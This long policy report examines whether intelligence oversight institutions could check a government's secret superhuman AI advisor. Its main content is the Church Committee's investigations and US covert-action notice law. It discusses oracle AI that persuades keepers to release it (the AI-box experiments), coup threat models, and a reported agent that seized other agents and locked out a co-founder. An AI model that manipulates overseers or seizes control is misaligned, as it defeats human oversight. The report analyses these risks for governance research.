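# Legislative and judicial oversight of secret state capabilities as a model for a national AI advisor

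## What a national AI advisor is and why its use is hard to see

Democracies let their governments keep some uses of power secret, and they have built institutions to oversee those uses for the public. The United States has an intelligence committee in each house of Congress and a surveillance court that meets in secret. Other countries rely on parliamentary committees, judge-led inquiries or standing boards of experts. These bodies developed to oversee spying, wiretapping and secret operations abroad. It is an open question whether they could also restrain a government with a newer kind of secret capability, an AI system that it alone controls and that gives better advice than any human expert.

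In this report, a national AI advisor is a question-answering AI that is better than human experts in most subjects and that one government controls and can consult in secret. As of late November 2026, there is no public evidence that any government has one, though some American agencies use commercial systems that partly fit this description.

### The oracle

Writers on AI safety described systems that only answer questions, which they call oracles, before the technology existed. Stuart Armstrong's *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* gives the usual definition of an oracle, which is a confined AI that has no physical manipulators and that people can interact with only through text messages. The paper is a shorter companion to *Thinking Inside the Box* (2012), which Armstrong wrote with Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom.

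Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) compares the oracle, which answers questions, with the genie, which carries out a high-level command and then waits for the next, and the sovereign, which acts on its own in pursuit of long-range goals. According to *Superintelligence 15*, a reading group's notes on the chapter, Bostrom thinks that each kind could more or less emulate the others, and that anyone able to build a good oracle could probably also build a generally capable AI. So a government that limits its advisor to answering questions is making a choice it could later reverse.

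Most of this literature is about the danger from the oracle itself. Armstrong mainly fears that it would talk its keepers into releasing it. He cites role-playing experiments in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety writer, played the boxed AI and persuaded three of five human gatekeepers to let him out, though each gatekeeper stood to earn $10 by refusing. Yudkowsky has also argued that answering questions can't be cleanly separated from having goals, because a system needs goals of some sort to decide how to search for an answer.

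A national AI advisor raises a separate problem, which would remain even if engineers solved all of that. In his case for building oracles, Armstrong argues that groups with opposed values would never agree on what a safe autonomous AI is, since each would want its own values inside it. They would all agree on a safe oracle, which stays in its box and answers accurately. In his illustration, the difference between Hitler and Gandhi is irrelevant to the design. This makes the engineering much simpler, but it creates the problem for citizens of the country that owns the oracle, because an oracle that is safe in this sense would serve either man equally well. Bostrom also notes that an oracle that works exactly as intended is still open to misuse. Armstrong proposes sealing the machine in a box, limiting its output to "yes", "no" or "undetermined", and checking a random sample of its answers,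 but these precautions don't help much here because the owner would run all of them.

### How answers turn into power

A government could do a great deal with an AI that only produces text. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by the AI research organisation Forethought, lists strategic planning, persuasion, weapons design and cyber offence as the capabilities that matter most for seizing power. It treats exclusive access to them as itself a danger. Forethought expects such systems to think orders of magnitude faster than people, so one day of running time might equal a month or a year of human thought. A leader with such a system could find legal weak points in a constitution's safeguards, or test a propaganda campaign against every likely reply before launching it. In weapons research, part of the advantage is secrecy, because a project with fewer human engineers has fewer people who might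 expose it. Cyber operations are the extreme case, because a working attack program is itself text and little remains to be done once the system has written it.

There is a fair objection to carrying this argument over to an advisor. Forethought's scenarios lean heavily on AI that does things, such as robots that replace soldiers or software that replaces civil servants. An advisor replaces the planners and leaves the doing to people, and people sometimes refuse. Forethought's later essay, *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*, gives the example of South Korea in 2024, where several military commanders refused orders during a constitutional crisis and probably prevented something worse. How much protection this gives depends on how many hands the answer needs. Three questions make useful test cases:

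- How can we destabilise this foreign currency without anyone identifying us?
- How can we defeat the domestic opponents of this bill?
- Which people in these records, which we hold lawfully, are likely to leak secrets?

Acting on the answer to the currency question takes the most people. Somebody has to move money, place trades and maintain a cover story, and any of those people could refuse. Governments ask pollsters and party managers the second question every day, and its wording doesn't show whether the answer will be a better speech or a list of each opponent's private weaknesses. For the third question, most of the work is done once the answer arrives. Nobody has collected new information or followed anyone, yet a person named on the list may lose a job or come under investigation as a result.

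### Secrecy, and what a question leaves behind

Governments protect secrets with three rules. Classification assigns information a level of secrecy. An American executive order of 2009 set out three levels, Confidential, Secret and Top Secret, according to how much damage disclosure could do to national security. Clearance certifies, after a background investigation, that an employee may see material up to a given level. Under the need-to-know rule, a cleared official may see a particular secret only if the job requires it, so someone with a Top Secret clearance may see very few of the files marked Top Secret. The most sensitive programmes add compartments, each with its own list of permitted readers.

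Executive officials administer all three rules, so the branch that overseers are supposed to watch usually decides what is secret and who needs to know it. Members of Congress do not need clearance, because their office entitles them to access, but the need-to-know rule still applies to them, and most never learn that a given programme exists.

Older kinds of secret operations leave traces because they need budgets, aircraft, foreign contacts and dozens of staff, some of whom may object or talk to a reporter. Asking the advisor a question requires only one cleared official at a keyboard. The only sure trace is a query log recording who asked what, when, and what the advisor answered, and that log exists only if somebody has decided to keep it. An official can then put the answer in an ordinary memo under their own name.

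The company that supplied the model may know nothing either. Forethought points out that government contracts often require zero data retention, under which the supplier keeps no copy of the prompts or the replies, and that legislatures often lack both access and technical capacity. (Lawyers have a name, the "double black box", for state secrecy wrapped around software whose workings are themselves obscure.)

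However, Forethought also points out that AI systems are in principle much easier to audit than people, because they write out their reasoning and create records as they work. A minister's private conversation with a trusted aide leaves no record to audit. An AI advisor with a complete log would be more visible than the human advisers it displaced, if someone outside the executive could read the log. Secrecy rules are the main obstacle to that access, and the technology is only a minor one.

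### Four forms of oversight

Oversight here means review of executive conduct by people who do not answer to the executive and who have some power to obtain information or impose consequences. A president's own task force does not qualify, however critical its members are.

Oversight of secret activity takes four main forms, two of which are inquiry and notice. In an inquiry, a committee or commission takes evidence about what officials did, usually after a leak or scandal, and publishes what it can. The best-known example is the US Senate's Church Committee, which investigated the intelligence agencies in 1975 and 1976. Notice is a legal duty to tell an overseer about an activity, but it does not give the overseer power to forbid the activity. American presidents must notify Congress of covert action, which is activity meant to influence conditions abroad without revealing the government's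 role.

Prior approval is stronger. It makes an activity unlawful until a court or legislature approves it. For example, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, or FISA court, rules in secret on requests for surveillance. Expert review, the fourth form, gives a standing body of specialists the clearances and authority to read secret files over many years and report what they find. Canada and the Netherlands have such bodies.

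All four forms of oversight depend on someone noticing that there is something to review, and a question to an advisor is easy to miss. An inquiry begins only after exposure, and asking a question seldom leads to exposure. Notification and prior approval both start with an official recognising that the rule covers the question. Expert reviewers can find what nobody reported to them, but only in records that exist.

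### What governments hold in late 2026

American agencies gained a formal route to the newest commercial models on 2 June 2026, when President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. The lawyers Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) describe how the order works in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*. Agencies first develop a classified process for measuring how capable a model is at cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which conducts electronic spying and protects classified networks, then consults other officials and decides which models count as "covered frontier models". The developer of a covered model may give the government access for up to 30 days before wider release. The developer and the government together choose the "trusted partners" who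 get access next. Participation is voluntary, and the order explicitly states that it creates no licensing or preclearance requirement. Britain's AI Security Institute also tests models before release by agreement with the companies.

Events soon made it harder to call the arrangement voluntary. On 12 June Washington imposed an export control on Mythos 5 and Fable 5, the two most powerful models of the AI company Anthropic, which forced the company to cut off access to them. The Straits Times' *CIA boss compares cutting-edge AI to nuclear weapons* describes this as the first time any government has forced the withdrawal of a frontier model. On 26 June officials partly lifted the control, letting a limited group of American partners use Mythos again. The same day OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to very few customers and agreed to let the government vet them one by one. Critics called the result a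 de facto licensing scheme, which seems accurate. Four days later the CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, said it would not be misplaced to liken the capabilities of such models to "digital nuclear weapons".

NSA analysts had been using Mythos to find weaknesses in classified American networks until the administration made Anthropic pull the model back, according to *American Intelligence Is in Crisis. Where's Congress?*, an opinion piece in The Bulwark by one of the drafters of the 2004 intelligence reform law. The piece is openly hostile to the administration, and it is a single account. If it is right, the NSA was a customer that did not own its best tool and could lose it through a feud the writer considers more political than technical. Forethought cites press reports that Claude, Anthropic's family of models, was involved in the raid on Venezuela's Nicolás Maduro and helped with targeting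 in the fighting with Iran.

The White House has since put AI policy under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. On 4 October Trump named him to lead a new Super Intelligence Force, in which the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the head of the federal personnel office and the Pentagon's chief technology official also have leading roles, according to KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026). The name does not imply greater capability. STL.News' *Trump Creates 'Super Intelligence Force' for AI Policy* (2026) explains that an executive order of 29 September required agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence".

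The Force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on the federal government's role. If that period began with the announcement, the report is due around the start of February 2027. According to Cybernews' *Trump announces "Super Intelligence Force" to ensure America dominates in AI*, the Force's charter covers how the government learns of breaches, hacks and other incidents, and the Force answers to the president and his chief of staff. All four leaders Trump named are executive officials, so the Force does not provide oversight, though it may turn out to be useful.

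The main official addition since then is also aimed at misuse outside the government. On 5 November the Justice Department announced its own Super Intelligence Task Force, based on a memorandum of 13 October. The National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* lists its six tasks, which include coordinating prosecutions and serving as the department's contact with Clayton's group. The task force targets misuse by foreign states, criminal organisations, and individuals or companies that break the law. None of its tasks mentions the government's own use of AI. Congress may take more interest. Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) expects the Democratic majorities elected that month to open investigations, but into the AI companies and their dealings with the administration.

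In mathematics, these systems perhaps do not fall very far short of a superhuman advisor. Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter of 26 November, *AI #196*, reports that Claude and Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann Hypothesis, the most famous open problem in number theory, and that Anthropic then cut the machine-checkable proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. The same issue calls AI writing remarkably bad and relays a start-up's account of an OpenAI agent that took over the firm's other agents and locked a co-founder out of his main means of controlling them. The mathematical results are weak evidence about political strategy, in either direction, because a computer can check a proof but nothing comparable can check a plan to outmanoeuvre a bill's opponents.

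The larger difference is access. Mowshowitz describes people using Fable 5.2, a successor to one of the models that Washington had withdrawn in June, as an everyday product, and OpenAI and Google sell strong rivals to it. The June order gives the government a head start of at most 30 days on any one model, plus however long the trusted partners have exclusive access. After that, the bill's opponents can buy a subscription and also ask how to pass or defeat it. By contrast, the opponents of whoever holds a national AI advisor would have nothing equal to it.

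## How the Church Committee investigated secret programmes after they were exposed

The Senate created the Church Committee, chaired by the Idaho Democrat Frank Church, in January 1975, when most of the programmes it would investigate had already ended. Some had run for twenty years without anyone outside the executive looking closely at them. The committee's work is strong evidence that a legislature can reconstruct secret programmes after the fact, but the Senate began its investigation only after some of them had been exposed.

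### From the Family Jewels to the Senate vote

In May 1973 James Schlesinger, the director of the CIA, heard that his officers had dealt with the White House unit behind the Watergate break-in. He ordered all employees to report anything that might have violated the agency's charter, which kept it out of domestic security work. The replies came to 693 pages, which the staff member in charge flippantly named the Family Jewels. Robarge (2024), in *Evolution of Surveillance Policies*, estimates that about 30 per cent of the pages are duplicates, blanks, cover sheets and the like.

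William Colby, Schlesinger's successor, felt obliged to tell the agency's overseers in Congress about the compilation. One of them was Lucien Nedzi, who chaired the House subcommittee on intelligence and whom Colby briefed in 1973, according to Haines (1998), in *The Pike Committee Investigations and the CIA*. (Robarge and Haines both wrote as historians employed by the CIA, which is worth remembering when they describe its critics.)

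The public first learned of the CIA's spying on the antiwar movement on 22 December 1974, when the reporter Seymour Hersh described it on the front page of The New York Times. Five weeks later the Senate voted 82 to 4 to investigate. Hersh's source is still unknown. A member of Congress responsible for overseeing the CIA had known of the file for more than a year, but the inquiry began only after the newspaper story.

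The Senate had twice voted down a joint committee to oversee intelligence, by 59 to 27 in 1956 and by 61 to 28 in 1966. Robarge attributes the later change of mood to Vietnam, Watergate and the departure of the senior members who had protected the agencies since the 1940s. President Gerald Ford tried to get ahead of Congress by appointing a commission under his vice-president, Nelson Rockefeller. He undermined this effort by telling visiting newspaper editors that he wanted to keep the inquiry away from sensitive matters such as assassination plots, which few people had known about until he mentioned them (Prados and Jimenez-Bacardi, 2015, *White House Efforts to Blunt 1975 Church Committee Investigation into CIA Abuses*).

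### Bargaining for documents

The Church Committee had six Democrats and five Republicans. Its one-year deadline was later extended to 16 months, and its staff peaked at 150, according to the U.S. Senate Historical Office's *Senate Select Committee to Study Governmental Operations with Respect to Intelligence Activities*. Its legal position was strong. The law already forbade agencies to withhold information that a properly constituted congressional inquiry needed. The CIA's general counsel advised in April 1975 that he could find no express authority for Congress to publish classified material, but that the Constitution at least partly protected Congress from consequences if it did.

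However, the executive had the files. In February Colby agreed to release CIA employees from their secrecy oaths when they dealt with the committee, and in return Church agreed that his investigators would sign secrecy agreements. On 5 March Ford promised Church and the vice-chairman, John Tower, that he would cooperate, but he declined to put the promise in writing and proposed to consider requests case by case. Dick Cheney, then a deputy assistant to the president, marked his decisions on the committee's list of requests. Prados and Jimenez-Bacardi found that he refused 11 of the 20 special studies the committee asked for, including the CIA's own post-mortem on the Bay of Pigs, the failed invasion of Cuba in 1961.

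The CIA meanwhile sorted its records into four levels of access:

1. Investigators could not see the most sensitive records, including memos to and from the president. They could only hear briefings about them.
2. They could read "fondling files" only at the agency that had produced them.
3. They could have copies of less sensitive papers after the agency had removed details.
4. They could have complete copies of the rest.

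The committee also had to know what to ask for. A White House summary of a 1949 policy review noted that the review cited two other reports that the committee did not know about but might find interesting. When the inquiry reached covert operations in May, the White House told Colby to brief only Church and Tower, in general terms, from a text the president's lawyer had checked.

The U.S. Senate Historical Office gives a more favourable account, in which documents often came late but the staff had unprecedented access. Both accounts can be right, because the White House memos cover the spring of 1975 and the committee worked for another year. In March, for example, the White House meant to protect nearly all of the Family Jewels file, yet it later became one of the staff's main guides. In hindsight, the early refusals look like initial negotiating positions, and Ford had reason to make concessions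 while newspapers were following the investigation closely.

### What the committee found

By the end the staff had interviewed some 800 witnesses and gone through 110,000 documents. The main surveillance programmes were these:

| Programme | Agency | Years | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| HTLINGUAL | CIA | 1952–73 | Recorded the envelopes of 2.7 million letters to and from the Soviet Union and opened more than 215,000 |
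| CHAOS | CIA | 1967–73 | Looked for foreign backing of American protest; indexed 300,000 names and kept files on about 7,200 Americans |
| SHAMROCK | NSA | 1945–75 | Copied international telegrams, 150,000 a month at its peak |
| MINARET | NSA | 1967–73 | Screened intercepted messages against watch lists and produced over 3,900 reports on Americans |
| COINTELPRO | FBI | 1956–71 | Disrupted and discredited political groups |

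The NSA ran both programmes without warrants. Three telegraph companies supplied the telegrams under a secret arrangement. According to the Church Committee's *Intelligence Activities and the Rights of Americans* (1976), FBI headquarters alone had opened more than 500,000 domestic intelligence files, and the bureau at one point kept a list of at least 26,000 people to round up in a "national emergency". The bureau investigated the NAACP, the civil rights organisation, for over 25 years and found nothing to contradict a report from the investigation's first year that the group tended to steer clear of communists.

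Through COINTELPRO, the FBI acted against people as well as watching them. The programme first targeted the Communist Party and later the Ku Klux Klan, the Black Panthers, antiwar organisers and Martin Luther King. Agents forged documents, falsely labelled members of violent groups as police informers, and sent anonymous letters, some of them meant to break up marriages.

The Church Committee had already published a separate report, *Alleged Assassination Plots Involving Foreign Leaders* (1975), in which it concluded that American officials had initiated plots to kill Fidel Castro of Cuba and Patrice Lumumba of the Congo. The plots against Castro involved poison cigars, a poison pen and organised criminals. The committee found that no foreign leader had died as a result of a plot that Americans initiated, but that officials had encouraged or known about coup plots in which Rafael Trujillo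 of the Dominican Republic, Ngo Dinh Diem of South Vietnam and the Chilean general René Schneider were killed.

Church had begun by comparing the CIA to a "rogue elephant", but his committee concluded that the agency had mostly acted on presidential authority, some of it vague and some explicit. That conclusion matters more for a national AI advisor than the comparison does. Every administration from Franklin Roosevelt's to Richard Nixon's had allowed agencies to handle essentially political intelligence, and often the president's role was to ask a question. Lyndon Johnson asked the FBI to compare senators' statements on Vietnam with the Communist Party line, and to run name checks on the staff of Barry Goldwater, his opponent in 1964. CHAOS began when Johnson asked who abroad was behind the antiwar protests. The CIA reported in November 1967 that it had found no significant foreign support,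 and the White House pressed it to look harder.

Ordinary checks had not caught these programmes. The Church Committee found that Congress seldom asked how the agencies spent their money and that most of the issues the programmes raised never reached a court. When they did, judges were reluctant to deal with them.

### What changed afterwards

The Senate created a permanent intelligence committee in 1976, by 72 votes to 22. The House followed in 1977, and Congress set up the FISA court in 1978. In February 1976, President Ford signed an executive order that banned political assassination and stopped the CIA and the NSA from opening American mail. The National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified records, attributes the assassination ban to the Church Committee's assassination report. The order did not apply to the FBI, but the attorney general, Edward Levi, introduced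 new guidelines for the bureau.

Robarge notes that Ford issued his order partly to protect the agencies from harsher limits that Congress seemed ready to impose. Congress tried to write a statutory charter defining what the agencies could and could not do, but failed to agree on one. Jimmy Carter's stricter order of 1978 lasted only until 1981. Congress's permanent changes therefore mostly governed who must be told of an activity or approve it, while many of the direct limits on conduct came from presidents, whose successors could rewrite them.

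### The report the House suppressed

The House opened its own inquiry the same year, with Nedzi as chairman. In June 1975 The New York Times revealed that Colby had briefed him on the Family Jewels two years earlier. His fellow Democrats revolted, and he resigned. The House started again in July under Otis Pike of New York, who wanted to know what the agencies cost and whether their work was any good. His committee concluded that they spent three to four times as much on foreign intelligence as they had told Congress. The head of Congress's audit office testified that he had no idea how much the CIA spent, because his staff had no access to its budget.

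Pike refused the conditions that Church had accepted, and insisted that his committee could declassify documents on its own. In September it released part of a CIA summary from the eve of the 1973 Middle East war. Officials objected to four words, "and greater communications security", which they said would reveal that the United States could monitor Egyptian communications. (According to Haines, Henry Kissinger, the secretary of state, had already given the same information to two journalists for a book.) Ford cut off the committee's access to all classified documents. Two weeks later he restored it, and Pike agreed that the president would settle future disputes over publication. Prados and Jimenez-Bacardi judge Pike more favourably in *The CIA's Constitutional Crisis*, and credit him with a procedure for congressional declassification that later investigators might reuse.

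The peace ended in January 1976, when the House committee gave the CIA one day to review a 338-page draft report and then voted 9 to 7 to publish it. On 29 January the full House, most of whose members had not read the report, voted 246 to 124 to withhold it until the president certified that it would do no harm. The Village Voice, a New York weekly, printed a leaked copy on 16 February. The House investigated the leak but never found the source. In the uproar it ignored the committee's recommendations, which even Haines calls solid.

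Ford had tried to stop the Senate too. *Senate Panel, Reporting on C.I.A., Asserts U.S. Aides Were Involved in Plots*, a press account from the time, reports that in November 1975 he sent Senate leaders personal letters asking them not to release the assassination report, and that the Senate refused to suppress or alter it. Pike's committee had an inexperienced staff, a lopsided majority and a habit of demanding documents overnight, so its failure doesn't tell us much about which of these mattered most, or whether a committee has to accept the executive's terms if it wants to publish. Pike ended up agreeing with Church's committee on the main point, that the CIA had done what the White House wanted.

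### Patrols and alarms

In a 1984 article, *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, the political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz named two styles of oversight. In police-patrol oversight, legislators examine a sample of agency activity on their own initiative, looking for violations. In fire-alarm oversight, they set up rules and procedures that let citizens and interest groups examine decisions, complain about them and seek a remedy, and legislators step in when somebody complains. McCubbins and Schwartz were answering critics who said that Congress neglected oversight. They argued that it sensibly preferred fire alarms, because patrols take up time on conduct nobody objects to, while alarms direct members to the problems their voters care about.

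The argument depends on the injured party knowing about the injury, which secrecy prevents. The Church Committee made this point by comparing intelligence abuses with earlier crackdowns such as the internment of Japanese Americans. Those victims knew what the government was doing to them and could challenge it, but the target of a covert programme may never suspect that the government caused his troubles. The alarm about a secret programme therefore usually has to come from an insider or from someone who obtains insiders' papers.

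The history bears this out:

- In 1970 a former Army intelligence officer described in a magazine how the Army was tracking protesters, and by the time the Senate held hearings in 1971 the press coverage had pushed the Pentagon to cut the programme back.
- In March 1971 a group calling itself the Citizens' Commission to Investigate the FBI burgled a bureau office in Media, Pennsylvania, and sent the files to newspapers. COINTELPRO had been secret until then, and the FBI ended it that year.
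- Hersh's 1974 story brought on the Senate and House inquiries.
- In December 2005 The New York Times revealed that the NSA was eavesdropping without warrants, after holding the story for about a year at the government's request.
- In 2013 Edward Snowden, who worked for an NSA contractor, gave journalists documents on the agency's bulk collection of phone records and other surveillance.

Once the exposure of some secret programmes had prompted an investigation, the Church Committee could search for others. Nobody had leaked SHAMROCK or MINARET to the press, and the public learned of them through the committee's work. People involved in secret programmes had kept quiet for years, which is evidence against relying on human conscience as a safeguard. The Army programme had more than 1,500 operatives, and SHAMROCK ran for thirty years with the help of three private companies.

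Staff may restrain a secret programme even if they never disclose it, because their superiors can't be sure they will stay silent. CIA officers worried about the "flap potential" of opening mail. Schlesinger ended the mail-opening programme, HTLINGUAL, in 1973, before Hersh's story, after Colby advised him that the intelligence did not justify the political risk.

### The lawful channel

Employees have a narrow legal route for reporting secret abuses. Under the Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998, an employee takes an "urgent concern" to an inspector general, an official who investigates misconduct from inside the executive branch. Urgent concerns include serious abuses or violations of law in intelligence activities, but not differences of opinion about policy. The inspector general has 14 days to decide whether the complaint is credible, and then sends it to the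 head of the agency, who has seven days to pass it to the intelligence committees. If the inspector general rejects the complaint, the employee may approach the committees directly, but must first tell the agency head and follow instructions on how to do so securely. A separate law forbids reprisals but leaves enforcement to the president.

This route failed in 2019. An intelligence officer complained that President Trump had pressed Ukraine's president to investigate a political rival, and the inspector general, Michael Atkinson, found the complaint credible and urgent. The acting director of national intelligence withheld it from the committees because Justice Department lawyers advised that the president's conduct was not an intelligence activity and so fell outside the law. Atkinson told the committees that a complaint existed, and they received the text about six weeks after the officer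 filed it. Trump dismissed Atkinson the following April.

The position has since weakened. In January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general across the government without giving Congress the notice the law requires. That September a federal judge ruled the dismissals unlawful but declined to reinstate anyone. Lawfare's *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law* cites these firings as one reason to doubt that American institutions could handle an AI-driven growth in executive power. Forethought wants Congress to change the law so that national security whistleblowers can speak to it directly.

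A complaint about a national AI advisor would face both obstacles. The lawyers' 2019 reasoning would apply neatly to a president who personally asked the advisor a question. A complaint to the inspector general for the intelligence agencies goes next to the Director of National Intelligence, who now also leads the president's AI task force.

### An advisor with no staff to talk

Lawfare argues that replacing officials with AI systems would remove protections against abuse. Officials sometimes refuse unlawful orders, out of conscience and because a later government might prosecute them. They also sometimes disclose secrets, whereas developers would necessarily build government AI to keep them. Leaders who noticed this might give their most controversial tasks to AI. *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* (O'Keefe, 2026) focuses on the danger of scale, arguing that a wicked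 official can do limited damage, but a single AI system could eventually do the work of whole bureaucracies and cover its tracks.

Both pieces are mainly about AI that acts. If an AI advisor devised a plan, the people who carried it out could still raise an alarm, but no person would know its purpose from having worked it out. In the Congo case, an officer whom the Church Committee called Mulroney testified that he had refused an assignment from Richard Bissell, the CIA's head of covert operations, to take part in killing Lumumba. Bissell's request made Mulroney a witness, whereas a machine asked for a method would have had no reason to mention the conversation fifteen years later.

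Johnson's request about the senators is an even simpler case. FBI employees had to compare the speeches with the Communist Party line, and any of them could have remembered it when the committee's staff investigated. An AI advisor could make the comparison in minutes from public speeches, and perhaps only Johnson would know he had asked.

A machine can leave a far better record than a person. The assassination report spends about ninety pages on who had known of or authorised the plots against Castro. Bissell testified that he had assumed his director told the president. Others had worked under the doctrine of "plausible denial", arranging operations so that the president could credibly say he had not known. A complete log of the president's queries to an AI advisor would have shown whether he had asked about the plots. Forethought proposes that Congress require comprehensive logging of government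 AI use and class the logs as federal records, which would make it illegal to delete them at will.

This reply is strong on evidence but weaker on how an inquiry would get access to it. Under the CIA's 1975 rules, a president's exchanges with the advisor would belong to the first level, the records that investigators could only hear described. A log would also go unread until someone with the right to see it asked. It would serve routine patrols by overseers very well, but it would not raise an alarm unless its designers gave it a way to alert someone outside the executive, which Lawfare suggests as a question for research. The Family Jewels were also a good record, and Colby told Nedzi about them in 1973, but the inquiry began only after someone had talked to Hersh.

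## Notice to Congress of covert action and other intelligence activities

No statute required William Colby to brief Lucien Nedzi on the Family Jewels in 1973. Between 1974 and 1991, Congress made such briefings a legal duty, and American law now sets out who must be told about a secret operation, when, and in what form. The president still decides whether to go ahead, and the notice rules in *Title 50* of the U.S. Code, which collects federal law on war and national defence, do not require the committees' approval before an intelligence activity starts.

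### The general duty

The president must keep the Senate and House intelligence committees "fully and currently informed" of intelligence activities, including significant ones that the agencies expect to undertake. He must promptly report illegal activity and any corrective action he has taken or plans to take. The Director of National Intelligence and the agency heads have a similar duty, which also covers significant intelligence failures. The U.S. Code also requires them to give either committee the material it requests for its work, which since 2010 has explicitly included the legal basis for an activity.

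Officials must inform the committees only so far as this is consistent with "due regard" for protecting sources, methods and other exceptionally sensitive matters. But nothing in the law allows them to withhold information on the ground that telling the committees would itself be an unauthorised disclosure. An agency can cite the first clause to withhold information, and a committee can cite the second in reply. Tommy Ross, who advised the Senate majority leader Harry Reid on defence and intelligence, writes that the committees often have to negotiate for access with the agencies they oversee, and sometimes fail (Ross (2018), in *At a Crossroads, Part II*).

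Since 2022 an agency has also had to notify Congress before it sets up a controlled access programme (a secret intelligence programme with specially restricted access) or a new compartment inside one. The Director of National Intelligence must then brief the intelligence committees, the Appropriations committees and the party leaders of each house on each programme at least twice a year. If a government put an AI advisor in such a programme, these members should learn that it existed, but twice-yearly briefings on its activity could easily leave out what anyone had asked it.

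### The steps for a covert action

Covert action has stricter rules, which the U.S. Code lays out in this order:

1. The president determines that the action is necessary to support identifiable foreign policy objectives and is important to national security. He sets this out in a written finding. If there is no time to write one, someone must record his decision when he makes it and turn the record into a finding within 48 hours.
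2. The finding names every agency that will fund the action or take a significant part in it. It also discloses whether outsiders whom American government rules do not bind will do so. It cannot authorise a breach of the Constitution or of any statute, and outside the 48-hour emergency rule it cannot approve something that has already happened.
3. The president reports the finding in writing to both committees as soon as possible after he approves it and before the action starts.
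4. If he decides that extraordinary circumstances affecting vital interests make it essential to limit access, he may report to the Gang of Eight instead. These are the Speaker and minority leader of the House, the majority and minority leaders of the Senate, and the chair and ranking minority member of each intelligence committee. He must give them written reasons. The other committee members learn that a finding exists and receive a general description of it.
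5. Within 180 days he must either open the finding to all members of both committees or give the Gang of Eight a fresh statement of reasons for keeping it closed.
6. If he tells nobody in advance, he must fully inform the committees "in a timely fashion" and explain why he did not tell them earlier.

The president must give Congress new written notice of any significant change to a covert action and of any significant new undertaking under an existing finding. In deciding whether an undertaking is significant, the president must consider factors including the risk to life, the cost, and the diplomatic damage if it were disclosed.

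The president alone judges whether circumstances are extraordinary. He can also restrict access to a finding indefinitely, since each new statement of reasons starts another 180 days, and the law does not define "timely". Despite these large gaps, the required records are useful. A signed finding settles whether the president knew of an operation, which the Church Committee had struggled to establish about the assassination plots. The president must also record which members of Congress received each finding and when, so neither side can easily claim later that it did not know.

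### What counts as covert action

The statute defines covert action as activity "to influence political, economic, or military conditions abroad" where the government intends that its role "will not be apparent or acknowledged publicly". The definition excludes intelligence collection, traditional counterintelligence and traditional law enforcement. The most contested exclusion is for "traditional diplomatic or military activities or routine support to such activities".

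The statute also forbids any covert action intended to influence American political processes, public opinion, policies or media. Covert action by definition aims at conditions abroad, so the ban covers only foreign operations meant to have effects at home. A secret operation conducted wholly inside the United States isn't covert action, so these rules don't require a presidential finding or notice to the committees, though other laws may forbid the operation.

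Because of the military exclusion, the same conduct can fall under different rules depending on who is in charge. Navy commandos killed Osama bin Laden in 2011, but the Obama administration ran the raid under the CIA's authority, which brought it within the covert action rules. If the Pentagon had commanded the raid, the administration could have argued that it was a traditional military activity.

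Congress settled the argument over cyber operations in the military's favour. Since 2018 Title 10 of the U.S. Code, which governs the armed forces, has classed clandestine military operations in cyberspace as traditional military activity. It describes them as operations that the government intends "will not be apparent or acknowledged publicly", which is almost word for word the test for covert action. Suppose a government asked an AI advisor how to destabilise a foreign currency without being identified, and it suggested corrupting a central bank's records. The president would have to sign a finding before the CIA could do this, and would normally have to tell the intelligence committees first. The military's Cyber Command would probably need no finding to do it on the defence secretary's orders, and different committees would hear about it afterwards.

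### How the military reports

Those committees are the Armed Services and Appropriations committees of each house, which Title 10 calls the congressional defence committees. Their timetable depends on the type of operation:

| Activity | Who hears | When |
|---|---|---|
| Covert action | Intelligence committees or Gang of Eight | Before it starts, unless the president delays |
| Sensitive military operation | Defence committees | Within 48 hours afterwards |
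| Sensitive military cyber operation | Defence committees | Within 48 hours afterwards |
| Other offensive cyber operations, and significant defensive ones | Defence committees | At the next quarterly briefing |
| Counterterrorism and irregular warfare | Defence committees | At quarterly briefings (monthly for counterterrorism until December 2024) |

The U.S. Code defines sensitive military operations as those that try to kill or capture a particular person, defend American or partner forces, or free a captive from hostile foreign forces. Until 2021 the definition excluded operations in Afghanistan, Syria and Iraq, where American forces had done much of their fighting.

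Congressional committees must be told of a cyber operation within two days if it counts as "sensitive", but may otherwise wait up to three months for a quarterly briefing. Under the U.S. Code, an operation is sensitive if it is meant to achieve a cyber effect against a terrorist group, or against a country the United States is not openly fighting, and is rated medium or high on at least one measure, such as collateral effects, the risk of political retaliation or the risk of unwanted detection. The defence secretary can add other operations at his discretion. The Pentagon makes the ratings, so an operation its planners rate low on every measure is left for the quarterly briefing. The U.S. Code requires that briefing to cover operations, new presidential directives and delegations of authority, so legislators can also see how the executive's internal rules are changing.

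The 48-hour rule may also not cover preparation for an attack. *The Bloody Nose* (Ali, 2019), a law review article, argues that the rule does not change oversight of operations inside an adversary's networks that prepare for a conventional attack. Congress has since rewritten the definition of a covered operation, but it still requires an intended "cyber effect", and gaining access and waiting may not count as one.

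### Iran-Contra and the rules it produced

Congress passed its first notice law, the Hughes-Ryan Amendment, in December 1974, after press reports on the CIA's campaign against Salvador Allende in Chile. The law barred the CIA from spending money on a covert operation unless the president found it important to national security and reported it to Congress in a timely fashion. Reports went to as many as eight committees, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Procedures Under Which Congress Is To Be Informed of U.S. Intelligence*. A 1980 law cut the number to two and, in exchange, made prior notice the general rule. It also introduced the Gang of Eight. The Congressional Research Service (2019) cites observers who described earlier notices as oral, often cursory, and limited to committee leaders and one or two senior aides.

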